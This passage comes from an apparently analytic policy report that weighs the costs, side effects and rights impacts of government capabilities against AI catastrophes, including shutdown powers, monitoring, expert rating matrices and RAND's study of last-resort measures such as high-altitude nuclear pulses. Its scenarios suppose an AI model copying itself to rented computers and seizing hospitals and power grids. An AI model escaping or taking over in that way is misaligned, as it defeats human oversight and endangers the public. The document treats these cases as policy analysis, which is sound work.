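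The $75 billion covers only government spending and excludes side effects, some of which Mueller and Stewart list elsewhere in the 2011 article. They estimate that airport screening cost passengers $10 billion a year in lost time, and that security regulations cost the economy at least $30 billion a year in lost output. They also cite an estimate that airport delays caused about 500 extra road deaths a year because some travellers drove instead of flying, and they value those deaths at $3.2 billion. Adding these three items raises the yearly cost to about $118 billion and the threshold for small attacks from 1,667 to roughly 2,600. Leaving them out favoured the government, as Mueller and Stewart intended. But if a measure only just passed the test on government spending alone, an analyst would need to include them.

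### Deterrence, rare attacks and unseen benefits

Defenders of the spending can reply that there are few attacks because the measures work. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, has argued this about its body scanners. But an absence of attacks is just as consistent with few people having planned any.

Mueller and Stewart have some evidence on whether attacks were rare because security measures stopped them or because there were few capable terrorists. There were few plots in the months and years just after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. If the measures had been holding back many terrorists, more plots should have appeared in that period. They also point out that someone who only wants to kill people can easily choose a less protected target. They count 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks within the United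 States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 deaths. Many of the plotters had plans far beyond their abilities. The argument from timing is useful but not conclusive, because the public became more watchful and the police more active almost at once.

Some officials have claimed that the government has stopped many more plots than it can disclose. Dana Priest, a Washington Post reporter, asked agencies for examples, even in general terms, and received none. Mueller and Stewart also doubt that an agency would publicise its small successes and keep only the large ones secret.

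Rare, very large attacks are a more serious difficulty, since twelve years without one are weak evidence about an event that might happen once a century. The bottom rows of the table show how much the results depend on such attacks. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, reply that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is likely should spend money on tracking nuclear material and catching smugglers. This seems right, but it also reveals a weakness in their table, which applies the same R of 45% to every row. Guards at public buildings may reduce the risk from a car bomb, but they do almost nothing about a nuclear bomb, so R has to be estimated separately for each threat. Similarly, a possible AI-made pandemic is a reason to buy a shutdown capability only to the extent that shutting down models would prevent or limit one.

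Security measures can also have benefits that aren't in the formula, such as reducing fear. Mueller and Stewart cite research for DHS suggesting that a death from terrorism should count for about twice as much as one from a more familiar risk. That would at most halve the number of attacks needed to justify a measure. They also argue that officials who spend public money should be risk neutral, meaning they should base decisions on the expected loss and give no extra weight to the worst case.

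Insurance prices provide some evidence about p for terrorism. In 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year, from which Mueller and Stewart infer a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. The premium may understate the risk, since the US government had agreed to bear part of insurers' losses. Analysts don't have even an imperfect market price for the escape of a dangerous AI model. Even with decades of data on terrorism, studies of this kind remain quite limited, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Measures to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2026).

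### How an agency handled privacy: the body-scanner rule

American agencies sometimes run this calculation on a measure that intrudes on privacy. In 2008 TSA began installing body scanners at airports, which can find plastic explosives that a metal detector misses. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency should have asked for public comment and ordered it to do so. TSA published a proposal in 2013 and a final rule in March 2016. By the end of 2014 it had incurred about two-thirds of the $2.1 billion it expected the scanners to cost over ten years, so the analysis came too late to affect most of the decision.

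TSA's 2013 scanner proposal had no break-even analysis, and the agency kept its estimate of how much the scanners reduced risk classified. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, asked TSA to state the reduction in risk or, failing that, to provide a break-even analysis. It thought this work might well show that the scanners were the best option. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, objected to the secrecy and said the proposal failed to account for privacy.

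TSA's final rule on airport body scanners, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), includes a break-even analysis. TSA put their annual cost at $204.57 million and considered five types of aircraft that a hidden bomb might destroy. It valued each death at $9.1 million and added the price of the aircraft and the emergency response. The loss came to $1.1 billion for a Boeing 737-700 and $4.8 billion for an Airbus A380. To cover their cost, the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 years if the target were a 737-700, or one every 23.5 years if it were an A380.

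These modest-looking figures depend on what TSA counted. In 2011, Mueller and Stewart had put the cost of the scanners at $1.2 billion a year. At that price, the scanners would have to save a 737 about once a year to justify their cost. TSA's calculation also counts prevented attacks rather than attempts, so if the scanners stop half of all attempts, there have to be twice as many attempts. As evidence of the threat, TSA cited the men who tried to blow up airliners in December 2001 and December 2009, but both flights began abroad, so scanners at American airports could not have caught either man. TSA also left out the wider economic damage from an attack, which could be much larger than the direct loss and would make the scanners easier to justify.

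TSA gave privacy no monetary value, explaining that it had been unable to quantify the loss and that no commenter had offered a method. Its regulatory analysis discussed privacy in words, but the official summary table describes the security benefit under unquantified benefits and lists "N/A" under unquantified costs. Someone who read only the table would conclude that the scanners had no cost except money.

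About 1% of passengers refused the scanner and chose a pat-down. Each lost 150 seconds, which TSA valued at $1.88 and counted as a small cost of delay. Their choice is also evidence of how much they valued avoiding the scan, since they accepted both the delay and a hand search by a stranger. Some were probably worried about radiation, not privacy, and their choice is not evidence about the other 99%, who may have disliked the scan but disliked a pat-down more.

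TSA took its break-even question from Circular A-4, the budget office's instructions for analysing regulations. The question is how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs would need to be, before a rule's net benefit fell to zero. TSA quoted both halves but answered only the first. The second can be answered with TSA's own figures, which imply roughly 220 million scans a year. If the scanners save one 737-700 every four years, the benefit is about $269 million a year. Subtracting the cost of the scanners leaves $64 million, or about 29 cents per scan. If the average passenger would pay more than that to avoid the loss of privacy, the scanners' costs exceed their benefits.

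In 2012 Congress required scanner software that shows the officer a generic outline of a body, with marks where something may be hidden, instead of an image of the passenger. This was the main improvement in privacy, and it made the scanners much less intrusive without making them less effective. A court looks for this kind of improvement at the necessity stage of a proportionality test, but a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out privacy gives an agency no reason to look for it.

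TSA worked under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which applies again today. The White House budget office (OMB) revised the circular in November 2023, and the revision covered newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB withdrew the revision and restored the 2003 text on 12 February 2025, and its list of memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026. Two months after restoring A-4, OMB instructed agencies to return to the 1992 version of A-94, its guidance for federal spending programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). A rule that made AI developers maintain shutdown controls would normally come under A-4, while A-94 would be the natural guide for a federal monitoring centre. An agency that followed TSA's example could enter "N/A" for privacy in either case.

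### Adding side effects to the formula

Mueller and Stewart's formula has one place for costs, and it is easy to fill it with the government's budget alone. A capability against AI catastrophes needs at least three more terms:

- H, the yearly harm from merely holding the capability, such as lost privacy or the price of backup services
- q, the yearly chance of a false activation, and F, the harm that one would do
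- G, the harm from using the capability when the threat is real

Holding the capability does harm every year, and so, on average, does the risk of false activation. Both belong with the cost. Harm from justified use occurs only if the catastrophe threatens, so it reduces what the capability saves on that occasion. The break-even probability becomes:

p* = (C + H + q × F) ÷ (L × R − G)

The figures in this example are invented. A government spends $0.5 billion a year on a capability to shut down AI models across the country. The catastrophe the government fears would cost $10 trillion, and the capability would reduce that loss by 10%, or $1 trillion, after subtracting the harm from justified use. A false activation would cost $50 billion. For now, we assume that holding the capability harms nobody.

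| Assumption | Expected yearly cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects ignored | $0.5 billion | 0.05% a year |
| 1% yearly chance of false activation | $1 billion | 0.1% a year |
| 10% yearly chance of false activation | $5.5 billion | 0.55% a year |
| 1% chance, plus $2 billion of yearly harm from monitoring | $3 billion | 0.3% a year |

At a 1% chance of false activation, the side effects double the break-even probability. At 10%, they make it eleven times as high, and the government's own spending hardly matters. The last row adds the monitoring that officials may need to aim a shutdown. The harm from monitoring recurs every year, so even a fairly small annual harm can outweigh the risk of a $50 billion mistake.

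Nobody knows p, the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, to within a few tenths of a percentage point. Officials have more influence over q, the yearly chance of using the capability by mistake, since they can demand stronger evidence or a second opinion before anyone acts. It can therefore help to assume a value for p and calculate the q at which the capability breaks even. If p is 0.2%, the capability is worth $2 billion a year. Subtracting the $0.5 billion of spending leaves $1.5 billion, which equals the expected loss from a 3% yearly chance of a $50 billion mistake. The government would then have to design a procedure that leads to such a mistake less than about once in 33 years. It could compare that target with how often its agencies raise false alarms in exercises.

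To choose between designs, an analyst has to compare the extra benefit of each step with its extra harm, because the design with the lower break-even probability is not always better. Suppose that officials loosen the trigger so that they can act on weaker evidence. The capability now removes 12% of the loss instead of 10%, but the chance of false activation rises from 1% to 5%, and the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. The extra 2% is worth $200 billion in a catastrophe, and the extra false activations cost an average of $2 billion a year. The looser trigger is therefore better if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and worse if it is below. Both designs could easily pass the break-even test even if one of them wasted billions of dollars.

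R is probably the weakest number in such an example. Governments have never used a national shutdown of AI models against a real catastrophe, and if a model has already copied itself abroad, R could be close to zero. Lowering R from 10% to 1%, with the other figures in the second row unchanged, raises the break-even probability tenfold, to 1% a year. The $50 billion figure is also invented, though measurements of past internet shutdowns and software outages give some idea of its likely size.

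### When the possible loss is enormous

The break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows, and for the worst catastrophes it is so low that almost any measure passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose that AI could kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion. A shutdown capability that reduced this risk by 10% and misfired every year, at a cost of $50 billion each time, would still pass if the yearly chance of catastrophe were above about 0.015%. Few people would want such a capability, and nobody can say confidently whether the true chance is above that threshold.

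One reason for caution is that a capability can also cause a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 1 in 10,000 and a capability reduces it by a tenth, or 1 in 100,000. If the capability also adds a 1 in 100,000 chance that a future government uses it to establish a permanent tyranny, and tyranny would be as bad as the disaster, the added risk cancels the benefit. This example illustrates Sunstein's objection to one-sided precaution.

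Another check is to compare the capability with competing measures. If it passes a cost-benefit test by a factor of a thousand, many other measures will too, including some that remove as much risk with fewer mistakes. Huge stakes may therefore be a good reason to act against a threat, but they don't justify choosing the most harmful way to do it.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert all of them, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. In a simplified example, a country faces six threats. It would give up 20% of its consumption to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 18%. Each project passes its own cost-benefit test, but all six would take 108% of the country's consumption. The problem begins well before the total reaches 100%, because each project leaves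 people poorer and makes further cuts in consumption more painful. Martin and Pindyck derive a rule for choosing which catastrophes to avert, and they warn in their 2014 working paper that policies chosen one threat at a time can be far from optimal.

This result matters for a government's whole programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI, but it matters little for a single capability that costs $1 billion a year, a tiny share of American national income. It may also apply to non-monetary side effects. People might accept separate systems to monitor chatbot conversations, orders of synthetic DNA and rented computing power if they considered each one alone, and then find that the three together left them with less privacy than they would have agreed to.

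### Estimates of justified spending on catastrophic risk

Some economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much a government should spend on risks of this size. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reject a popular argument that governments should spend a great deal because vast numbers of people might live in the future. They say this argument would have governments reduce the risk of extinction even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democracy cannot do. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts the interests of the present generation, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

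Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's national income per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones then replaces this rough estimate with an economic model and finds that, in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, about four times the increase in counterterrorism spending that Mueller and Stewart thought excessive.

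The two results are compatible because Mueller and Stewart had decades of records showing that terrorists rarely kill many people, while Jones assumes a risk of death for everyone that many AI experts consider plausible but no record can confirm. Jones told Gilson (2026), for an article published by Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

These estimates differ in how far they cover side effects. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion concerns how much governments should spend, so it does not justify a capability that costs the government little but places a heavy burden on everyone else. Jones comes closer to including side effects, because he compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Most of that loss fell on businesses and workers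 rather than the government's budget, so much of it was a side effect by the definition used here. If Jones is right about what safety is worth, public spending and economic disruption must together fit within the same 1% or 5% of GDP. But GDP does not measure privacy or freedom of movement, so a society could stay within Jones's limit and still lose a lot of both.

His estimate is also a limit on what all measures together could be worth if they were effective. It doesn't support any particular measure, since a government could spend 1% of GDP on AI safety research and have no shutdown power.

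### Harms without a price

Surveys can put a rough value on some of the liberties that people lose, but other harms are harder to value, most clearly misuse. In principle, misuse fits the formula the same way false activation does, as a yearly probability multiplied by a loss. But nobody can estimate that probability well, least of all the agency that would hold the power. Leaving misuse out of the calculation treats its expected loss as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

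Analysts can still use the neglected half of the question in Circular A-4 and ask how large an unpriced harm would have to be to change the answer. In the invented example, with a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of false activation, the capability is worth $2 billion a year and costs $1 billion, for a net benefit of $1 billion. If it relies on monitoring the conversations of 100 million people, a harm to each of them equivalent to losing $10 a year would cancel that net benefit. This threshold gives officials and voters a specific figure to debate, which an entry of "N/A" does not.

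But the same $1 billion could represent a loss of $100,000 a year for each of 10,000 people whom the system wrongly flags and investigators then pursue. The formula produces the same result in both cases, so officials still have to ask Waldron's question about who bears the loss.

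## Expert ratings that score capabilities for side effects

A break-even calculation requires officials to judge whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is above some threshold, which nobody can do well. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid needing that probability by asking raters to imagine a series of crises and score how well each government capability would work in each one and how much harm it would do to others.

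### Planning under deep uncertainty

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI, because experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude and models can gain new abilities suddenly. The rules for official risk lists may also exclude AI threats. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

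*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A government could accept all of these forecasts and still not know whether to buy a shutdown mechanism or a monitoring centre.

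Planners call uncertainty "deep" when people cannot agree on the probabilities. They then look for options that do tolerably well in many futures rather than the best option for the most likely one, add cheap protection against the worst futures, and revise the plan when agreed warning signs appear. Dutch flood protection and American defence planning both use versions of this approach. Suppose one capability would completely solve a single kind of crisis, while another would help somewhat in eight kinds out of ten. The second is usually the safer choice unless planners have a forecast of that single crisis that they trust.

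The results depend heavily on which crises the planners imagine. The US government once derived its list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed the list toward terrorism. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues choose three yes-or-no characteristics for each of their four classes of threat and look for a crisis to match each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the characteristics are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, one characteristic is whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves repeatedly. Matching every combination in all four classes would give 32 crises, but the rating matrix has 28.

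This spreads the crises out but does not make the collection neutral. When several crises fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe one, which gives drastic measures more chances to prove useful. Every crisis also counts equally, so the mix of crises takes the place of probabilities, as the team acknowledges. Most of the crises could not happen in "Slow Burn", one of five scenarios for 2030 described by Britain's Government Office for Science. If that scenario comes true, the public will bear the side effects of many capabilities that the government has little reason to use.

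### Three gates and two scales

For each capability in each crisis, the rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates:

- **Applicable:** does the crisis create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government put it into use in time, without having prepared for it specifically?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

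If the capability is not applicable, the rater leaves everything else blank. Otherwise the rater scores it on two three-level scales. Effectiveness runs from 1, where the outcome is no different from doing nothing, to 3, where the capability changes the course of the crisis on a main objective. Externalities run from 1, for financial and operational cost only, to 3, for harm that lasts years after the government withdraws the measure or that falls on people who were exposed to little of the risk. Level 2, "significant", covers everything in between. The team chose coarse scales because a few raters can produce a reliable ordering more easily than precise scores.

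Two raters could still disagree because one imagines an early shutdown and the other a late one. Under the rating rules, raters therefore assume that the capability is used at the first moment when the need has arisen, a good-faith government would choose to act, and the capability would reach its target. They score effectiveness, necessity and externalities as of that moment.

Suppose a model copies itself to rented computers on Monday, the cloud provider notices strange activity on Tuesday, and the developer confirms the escape on Thursday. The rater scores a shutdown that happens on Thursday, when it may have to stop thousands of machines. A shutdown on Monday might have stopped ten, but nobody knew about the escape then. The rater judges deployability at a later point, just before delay would make the capability less effective or more harmful, because a government that starts from nothing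 needs time to improvise.

Standing capabilities such as monitoring get an earlier moment. Raters score them when somebody decides to do something risky, before anything has failed.

Raters also have to assume that helpful earlier capabilities are missing and that the capabilities that take over afterwards are available. For a shutdown, this means that no monitoring system has located the copies, but somebody can competently restore services once the danger is over. These assumptions push the externality score in opposite directions. Without monitoring, officials have to stop more machines than necessary, while good recovery keeps the outage short. A government with excellent monitoring and no recovery plan would therefore cause a different amount of harm from that recorded in the matrix.

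Because raters may not count a side effect twice, the scores also depend on which capability they assign it to. For example, a rater can count the loss of privacy from a monitoring system in the row for monitoring or the row for shutdowns, but not both.

### Five decision rules

A government chooses a decision rule and calculates the share of crises in which a capability meets the rule's conditions, rather than adding up the scores.

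| Decision rule | What the capability must achieve in a crisis | Does the externality score matter? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | Yes |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | No |
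| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, and the crisis threatens human existence | No |

A capability that did severe harm in every crisis could therefore rank first under the load-bearing and worst-case rules. This is easier to defend for the worst-case rule, since few side effects are as bad as extinction. The load-bearing rule also covers national-scale crises, in which an irreplaceable measure could easily do more harm than the crisis.

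The other rules guarantee less than their names suggest. Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that never backfires, but the rule only counts the crises in which a capability does well, so the top-ranked capability could still do severe harm in a fifth of crises. A government that wants capabilities that never backfire has to exclude any with an externality score of 3 in any crisis. Mengesha and colleagues also describe the do-no-harm strategy as "misuse-averse", although every score is for use by a government acting in good faith. The strategy therefore favours capabilities that do little harm when used honestly, and some of these can be easy to abuse. For example, secretly reading a few suspects' messages may do little harm to anyone else, but a government could use the same system to spy on journalists.

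None of the five rules uses the deployable gate, which instead shows what a government would have to prepare in advance.

### One cut-off capability in four crises

In this invented example, the capability is a power to cut an AI model off from the computers it runs on.

| Crisis | Applicable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape: a model has copied itself to rented computers | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 | Global catastrophe |
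| Takeover: a model that runs hospitals and power grids in many countries is seizing control of them | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 | Existential |
| Cyberattack: criminals are using a hosted model to attack a port | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | National |
| Pathogen: extremists have already released a virus that they designed with a model | No | – | – | – | Global catastrophe |

In the escape, other customers lose service for a few days. In the takeover, patients die because hospitals suddenly lose the model, and that harm remains after the order ends. The port could stop the cyberattack by disconnecting its own systems. Switching off a model does not stop a virus that is already spreading.

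The escape and the cyberattack count under the no-regret rule, so the share is 50%. Only the escape counts under the decisive-only rule (25%). Nothing counts under the do-no-harm rule (0%), because the cut-off always hurts somebody other than the state. The escape and the takeover count under the load-bearing rule (50%), and only the takeover counts under the worst-case rule (25%).

The no-regret and load-bearing shares are equal, but only the load-bearing share includes the takeover, where the side effects are worst. The two percentages alone don't show this difference.

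The list is so short that small changes in judgement have large effects. If a second rater gave the takeover an externality score of 2, the no-regret share would rise to 75% and the decisive-only share to 50%, while the load-bearing and worst-case shares would stay the same. The worst-case share also depends on how "worst case" is defined. Mengesha and colleagues give two formulas, one that requires an existential threat and one that also includes global catastrophes. The broader formula doubles the worst-case share in the example to 50%.

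### The pilot

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities. Each of the 13 received at most two ratings, all from the research team. They present the numbers as an illustration and say they do not hold strongly to the results.

Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met that rule in only 4% of crises (about one crisis), because coordination helps in almost every crisis but rarely resolves one by itself. Containing a deployed AI system met it in 32% (about nine crises), more than any other capability.

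If the order stays the same under most rules, a government could start preparing before it has decided how much side effects matter to it. But some of the stability comes from overlap between the rules. Four of the five accept a capability that is only partly effective, so anything that helps a little in many crises tends to do well under all four. The order changed under the one rule that requires a major effect. Coordination also has few side effects, so the rules' agreement at the top is little help in ranking capabilities that are both powerful and harmful.

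Containment is the difficult case. When the team compared existential crises with global catastrophes, the only capabilities that existential crises alone called for were those for containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. If this holds up, a government would keep its most disruptive powers for a few extreme events. Even a low rate of false alarms could then lead to more mistaken uses than justified ones.

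The team also judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would usually have to exist before the crisis began. Loss of control needed advance preparation most often, in 62% of the pairings of capability and crisis, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, for which governments already have institutions. A government that took this advice would hold many of these capabilities for years before using them.

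The full matrix would have 1,820 pairings of a capability with a crisis. If two raters each gave up to five answers per pairing, they would make up to about 18,000 judgements. The team has experimented with language models as raters, which would make this practical, but says that somebody must first check the models' ratings against experts' ratings.

### Testing the externality scale

The description of the externality scale mentions the duration and distribution of harm but not its size. Suppose a shutdown stops 50 million people from working for two days, all of them in the country under threat. It scores 2 because the harm does not last for years and falls on people who were at risk. A different shutdown cuts off 300 customers abroad for a week, and it scores 3 because the crisis hardly threatened them. The first shutdown passes the no-regret rule and the second fails it, although most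 people would probably consider the first far more harmful.

Distribution also stops affecting the score in the crises where governments would be willing to use the harshest measures. If a crisis threatens everyone on Earth, nobody is exposed to little of the risk, so a measure can reach level 3 only by causing harm that lasts for years. This is partly reasonable, since people who gain protection have less cause to complain about the harm a measure does them. But that harm may still be very unequal, as when a shutdown ruins one town's main employer and disrupts everyone else for only an afternoon. Recording the number of people harmed, the duration and the distribution separately would triple the work of scoring externalities, but a government could then set a limit for each.

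Three levels are also too few to show what most safeguards achieve. Requiring officials to stop only the affected machines might reduce the number of customers who lose service from a million to ten thousand, but the score could be 2 in both cases. The framework has no entry for safeguards, so raters have to describe them among the assumptions. Raters could instead treat "cut-off with a court order" and "cut-off without a court order" as separate capabilities. Officials could then see whether waiting for the court reduces effectiveness by more than it improves the externality score.

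The largest omission is the harm of merely holding a capability. Raters imagine the capability in use at one point in a crisis, so the score excludes the harm of reading people's conversations for ten years without a crisis, unless the rater decides to add it. Adding those ten years as another scenario would not help, because the capability isn't needed without a crisis, so it fails the applicable gate and the rater leaves the externality score blank. The score is also left blank for a false alarm. To capture these harms, raters would have to score the harm of holding a capability once, outside the crisis scenarios, and score mistaken use as a separate case.

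### How SURVEILLE scored intrusion on rights

SURVEILLE, an EU-funded project that ran from 2012 to 2015, had already tried to put the usefulness of security measures and their harm to rights into comparable numbers. In its first exercise, *Matrix of Surveillance Technologies* (Guelke, Sorell and colleagues, 2013) assessed 19 uses of 14 technologies in a fictional police investigation. Engineers scored usability, lawyers scored intrusion on fundamental rights, and a team of ethicists marked moral risks green, amber or red.

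Usability is the sum of ten yes-or-no points. A technology gets a point, for example, if it delivers something useful when used correctly, if it costs less than €50,000, if no more than two people are needed to run it, and if it records nobody except the target. The intrusion score is a product:

intrusion = weight of the right × depth of the intrusion × reliability × authorisation

Weight and depth are each 1, 2 or 4. Reliability is 1 if settled case law supports the assessment, ¾ if it rests on agreement among the project's lawyers, and ½ if it is a layperson's opinion. Authorisation is ¾ if a judge has approved the measure and 1 if not. The score is the product of these four values, so the maximum is 16.

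The lawyers gave a hidden microphone in a suspect's home the highest weight and the greatest depth, and case law was clear, so its intrusion score was 4 × 4 = 16. Its usability score was 8. A judge's approval would reduce the intrusion score to 12. That is still too high, because usability cannot exceed 10 and the project treats any intrusion above 10 as impossible to justify. Guelke and colleagues concluded that a judge should refuse permission. A microphone on a bus intruded less, with a score of 8, but also failed because its usability was only 3.

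Scheinin and Sorell (2015), in *Synthesis report from WP4*, trace this design to the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, who held that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important the competing aim must be. The steps from 1 to 2 to 4 make serious intrusions count disproportionately. The ceiling of 10 also keeps something of the idea that rights are limits and not just harms to be weighed, which the rules of Mengesha and colleagues do only in part. Where to put the limit is open to dispute, even within the project, where the ethicists thought that the microphone in the home could be justified by good evidence that the suspect was planning to kill.

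The formula's reliability factor lowers the intrusion score when the law is unsettled, so a new kind of surveillance looks less intrusive because no court has considered it yet. This flaw matters for AI. Suppose a government wants to read everyone's conversations with chatbots, and the lawyers give this the highest weight and depth. With settled case law, the score would be 16, or 12 with a judge's approval. Without case law, it would be 12, or 9 with a judge's approval, and the measure would no longer exceed the limit. A cautious assessor would leave the score at 16 and note the uncertainty beside it.

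Comparing the two scores also treats usability and intrusion as interchangeable, though they are different kinds of thing. Covert video in a public place scored 7 for usability and 8 for intrusion, and the team called it impermissible. Covert photography had the same intrusion score but scored 9 for usability, so it was rated "suspect", meaning that a judge's approval could justify it. Any two of the ten usability points would make that difference, including those for a low price and a small staff. But an intrusion on privacy doesn't seem more acceptable because the equipment costs €49,000 instead of €51,000.

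Just Security's *EU Funded Study Electronic Mass Surveillance Fails Drastically*, an account of the project's results by its own researchers, says that the method counts built-in privacy protection twice, because such protection both raises the usability score and lowers the intrusion score. A measure that scores 8 on both might move to 9 for usability and 7 for intrusion. Mengesha and colleagues forbid the reverse error of counting the same harm twice. SURVEILLE accepted double counting to encourage better designs, and its *Final Report Summary* singles out privacy protection as a way to redesign a measure until it passes every test. That is a good reason to look for safeguards, but counting them twice makes the gap between the two scores exaggerate what they achieve.

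SURVEILLE records some harms that the AI framework misses. The ethicists rated the risk that a mistake would lead to a search or arrest, and the risk that surveillance would damage trust and make people wary of one another. The lawyers put an asterisk on uses that significantly affected bystanders, to warn that these needed a separate justification.

The project's best-known result came from a second exercise. van Gulijk, Cayford and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Surveillance in the Context of Preventing a Terrorist Act*, gave the copying of all traffic on an undersea cable a usability score of 5 and an intrusion score of 16. Opening a suspect's luggage scored 8 for usability and ¾ for intrusion. The researchers concluded that electronic mass surveillance was legally impermissible, but said their technical assessment relied on "educated guesswork" because the programmes were classified.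 Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, pointed to this admission. Anderson had access to secret material as Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. He gave the project much less weight than official inquiries when considering whether such powers work, though he thought the idea of a matrix potentially useful.

His objection applies to the usability score of 5, not the score of 16. Under the project's rules, even perfect usability could not have outweighed the 16, so a defender of the surveillance would have to challenge the lawyers' assessment or the ceiling.

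### What a panel of experts can establish

RAND, an American research organisation, asked a larger group of experts a related question in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States assessed how feasible and desirable 11 categories of legal and policy measures were as ways to make AI developers reduce the risk of catastrophe. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in each round and can revise their answers after learning what the rest of the group thinks.

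The experts were not very optimistic about any category and rated most as uncertain on both counts. They ranked incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. They also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Events since then fit this fairly well. California and New York have reporting duties, but a federal shutdown power is still a bill.

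These results do not measure side effects alone. An expert may call mandatory audits undesirable because they would burden small companies, miss the real dangers, or reveal trade secrets, and the rating doesn't show which reason applied. Feasibility ratings similarly combine technical and political obstacles. A measure can be technically simple but politically hopeless, so a panel that considered only the technical side might well rank audits much higher. Mengesha and colleagues avoid the problem with desirability ratings by scoring effectiveness and externalities separately and by asking for reasons before scores.

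The experts in the RAND study grew more sceptical about feasibility from round to round. They may have learned from one another's arguments, drifted towards the majority, or reacted to the news, since a new US administration took office during the study. Agreement is better evidence that experts are right if they reached their views independently and have been right about similar questions before, but no government has a long record of AI shutdowns against which to check these experts' judgments.

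Ratings can show that a plan does not address a whole class of crisis, or that two options with the same benefit differ greatly in who gets hurt. They also show which assumption divides the raters. If one expert gives a shutdown an externality score of 1 and another gives it 3, the second may know of a hospital system that depends on the model, and officials can check whether it does. Ratings do not measure the size of the harm, however. Even if ten experts all choose a score of 2, officials cannot tell from it whether an outage would cost $50 million or $50 billion.

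Raters could improve by making testable predictions. Before a shutdown exercise, for example, each rater could write down which services will fail, how many customers will lose access and how long recovery will take. A government could then give more weight to the raters whose predictions came closest and judge how far to trust their other scores.

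## Technical studies and exercises on monitoring and last-resort measures

Nobody has ever switched off the world's internet or set off a nuclear weapon to stop a runaway AI model, so analysts have to predict how such measures would affect the public from engineering knowledge and exercises in which people act out a crisis. Most claims about the side effects of standing measures that look more modest, such as checks on where AI chips are located, are also still predictions.

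### Three measures of last resort

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures against an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. In theory, all three could have worldwide effects, and the United States could start them alone and at short notice.

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disrupt or destroy electronics on the ground. This would be a poorly targeted way to disable an AI. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large data centres may protect their machines especially well, whereas long cables pick up more of its energy than short ones. Vermeer thinks a pulse might disrupt the power grid even if it did not destroy the computers. In that case, much of the AI's hardware would survive while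 nearby hospitals and homes lost electricity. The only way to find out how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off.

The attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike to other governments, and some might retaliate. In a rough example, Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations.

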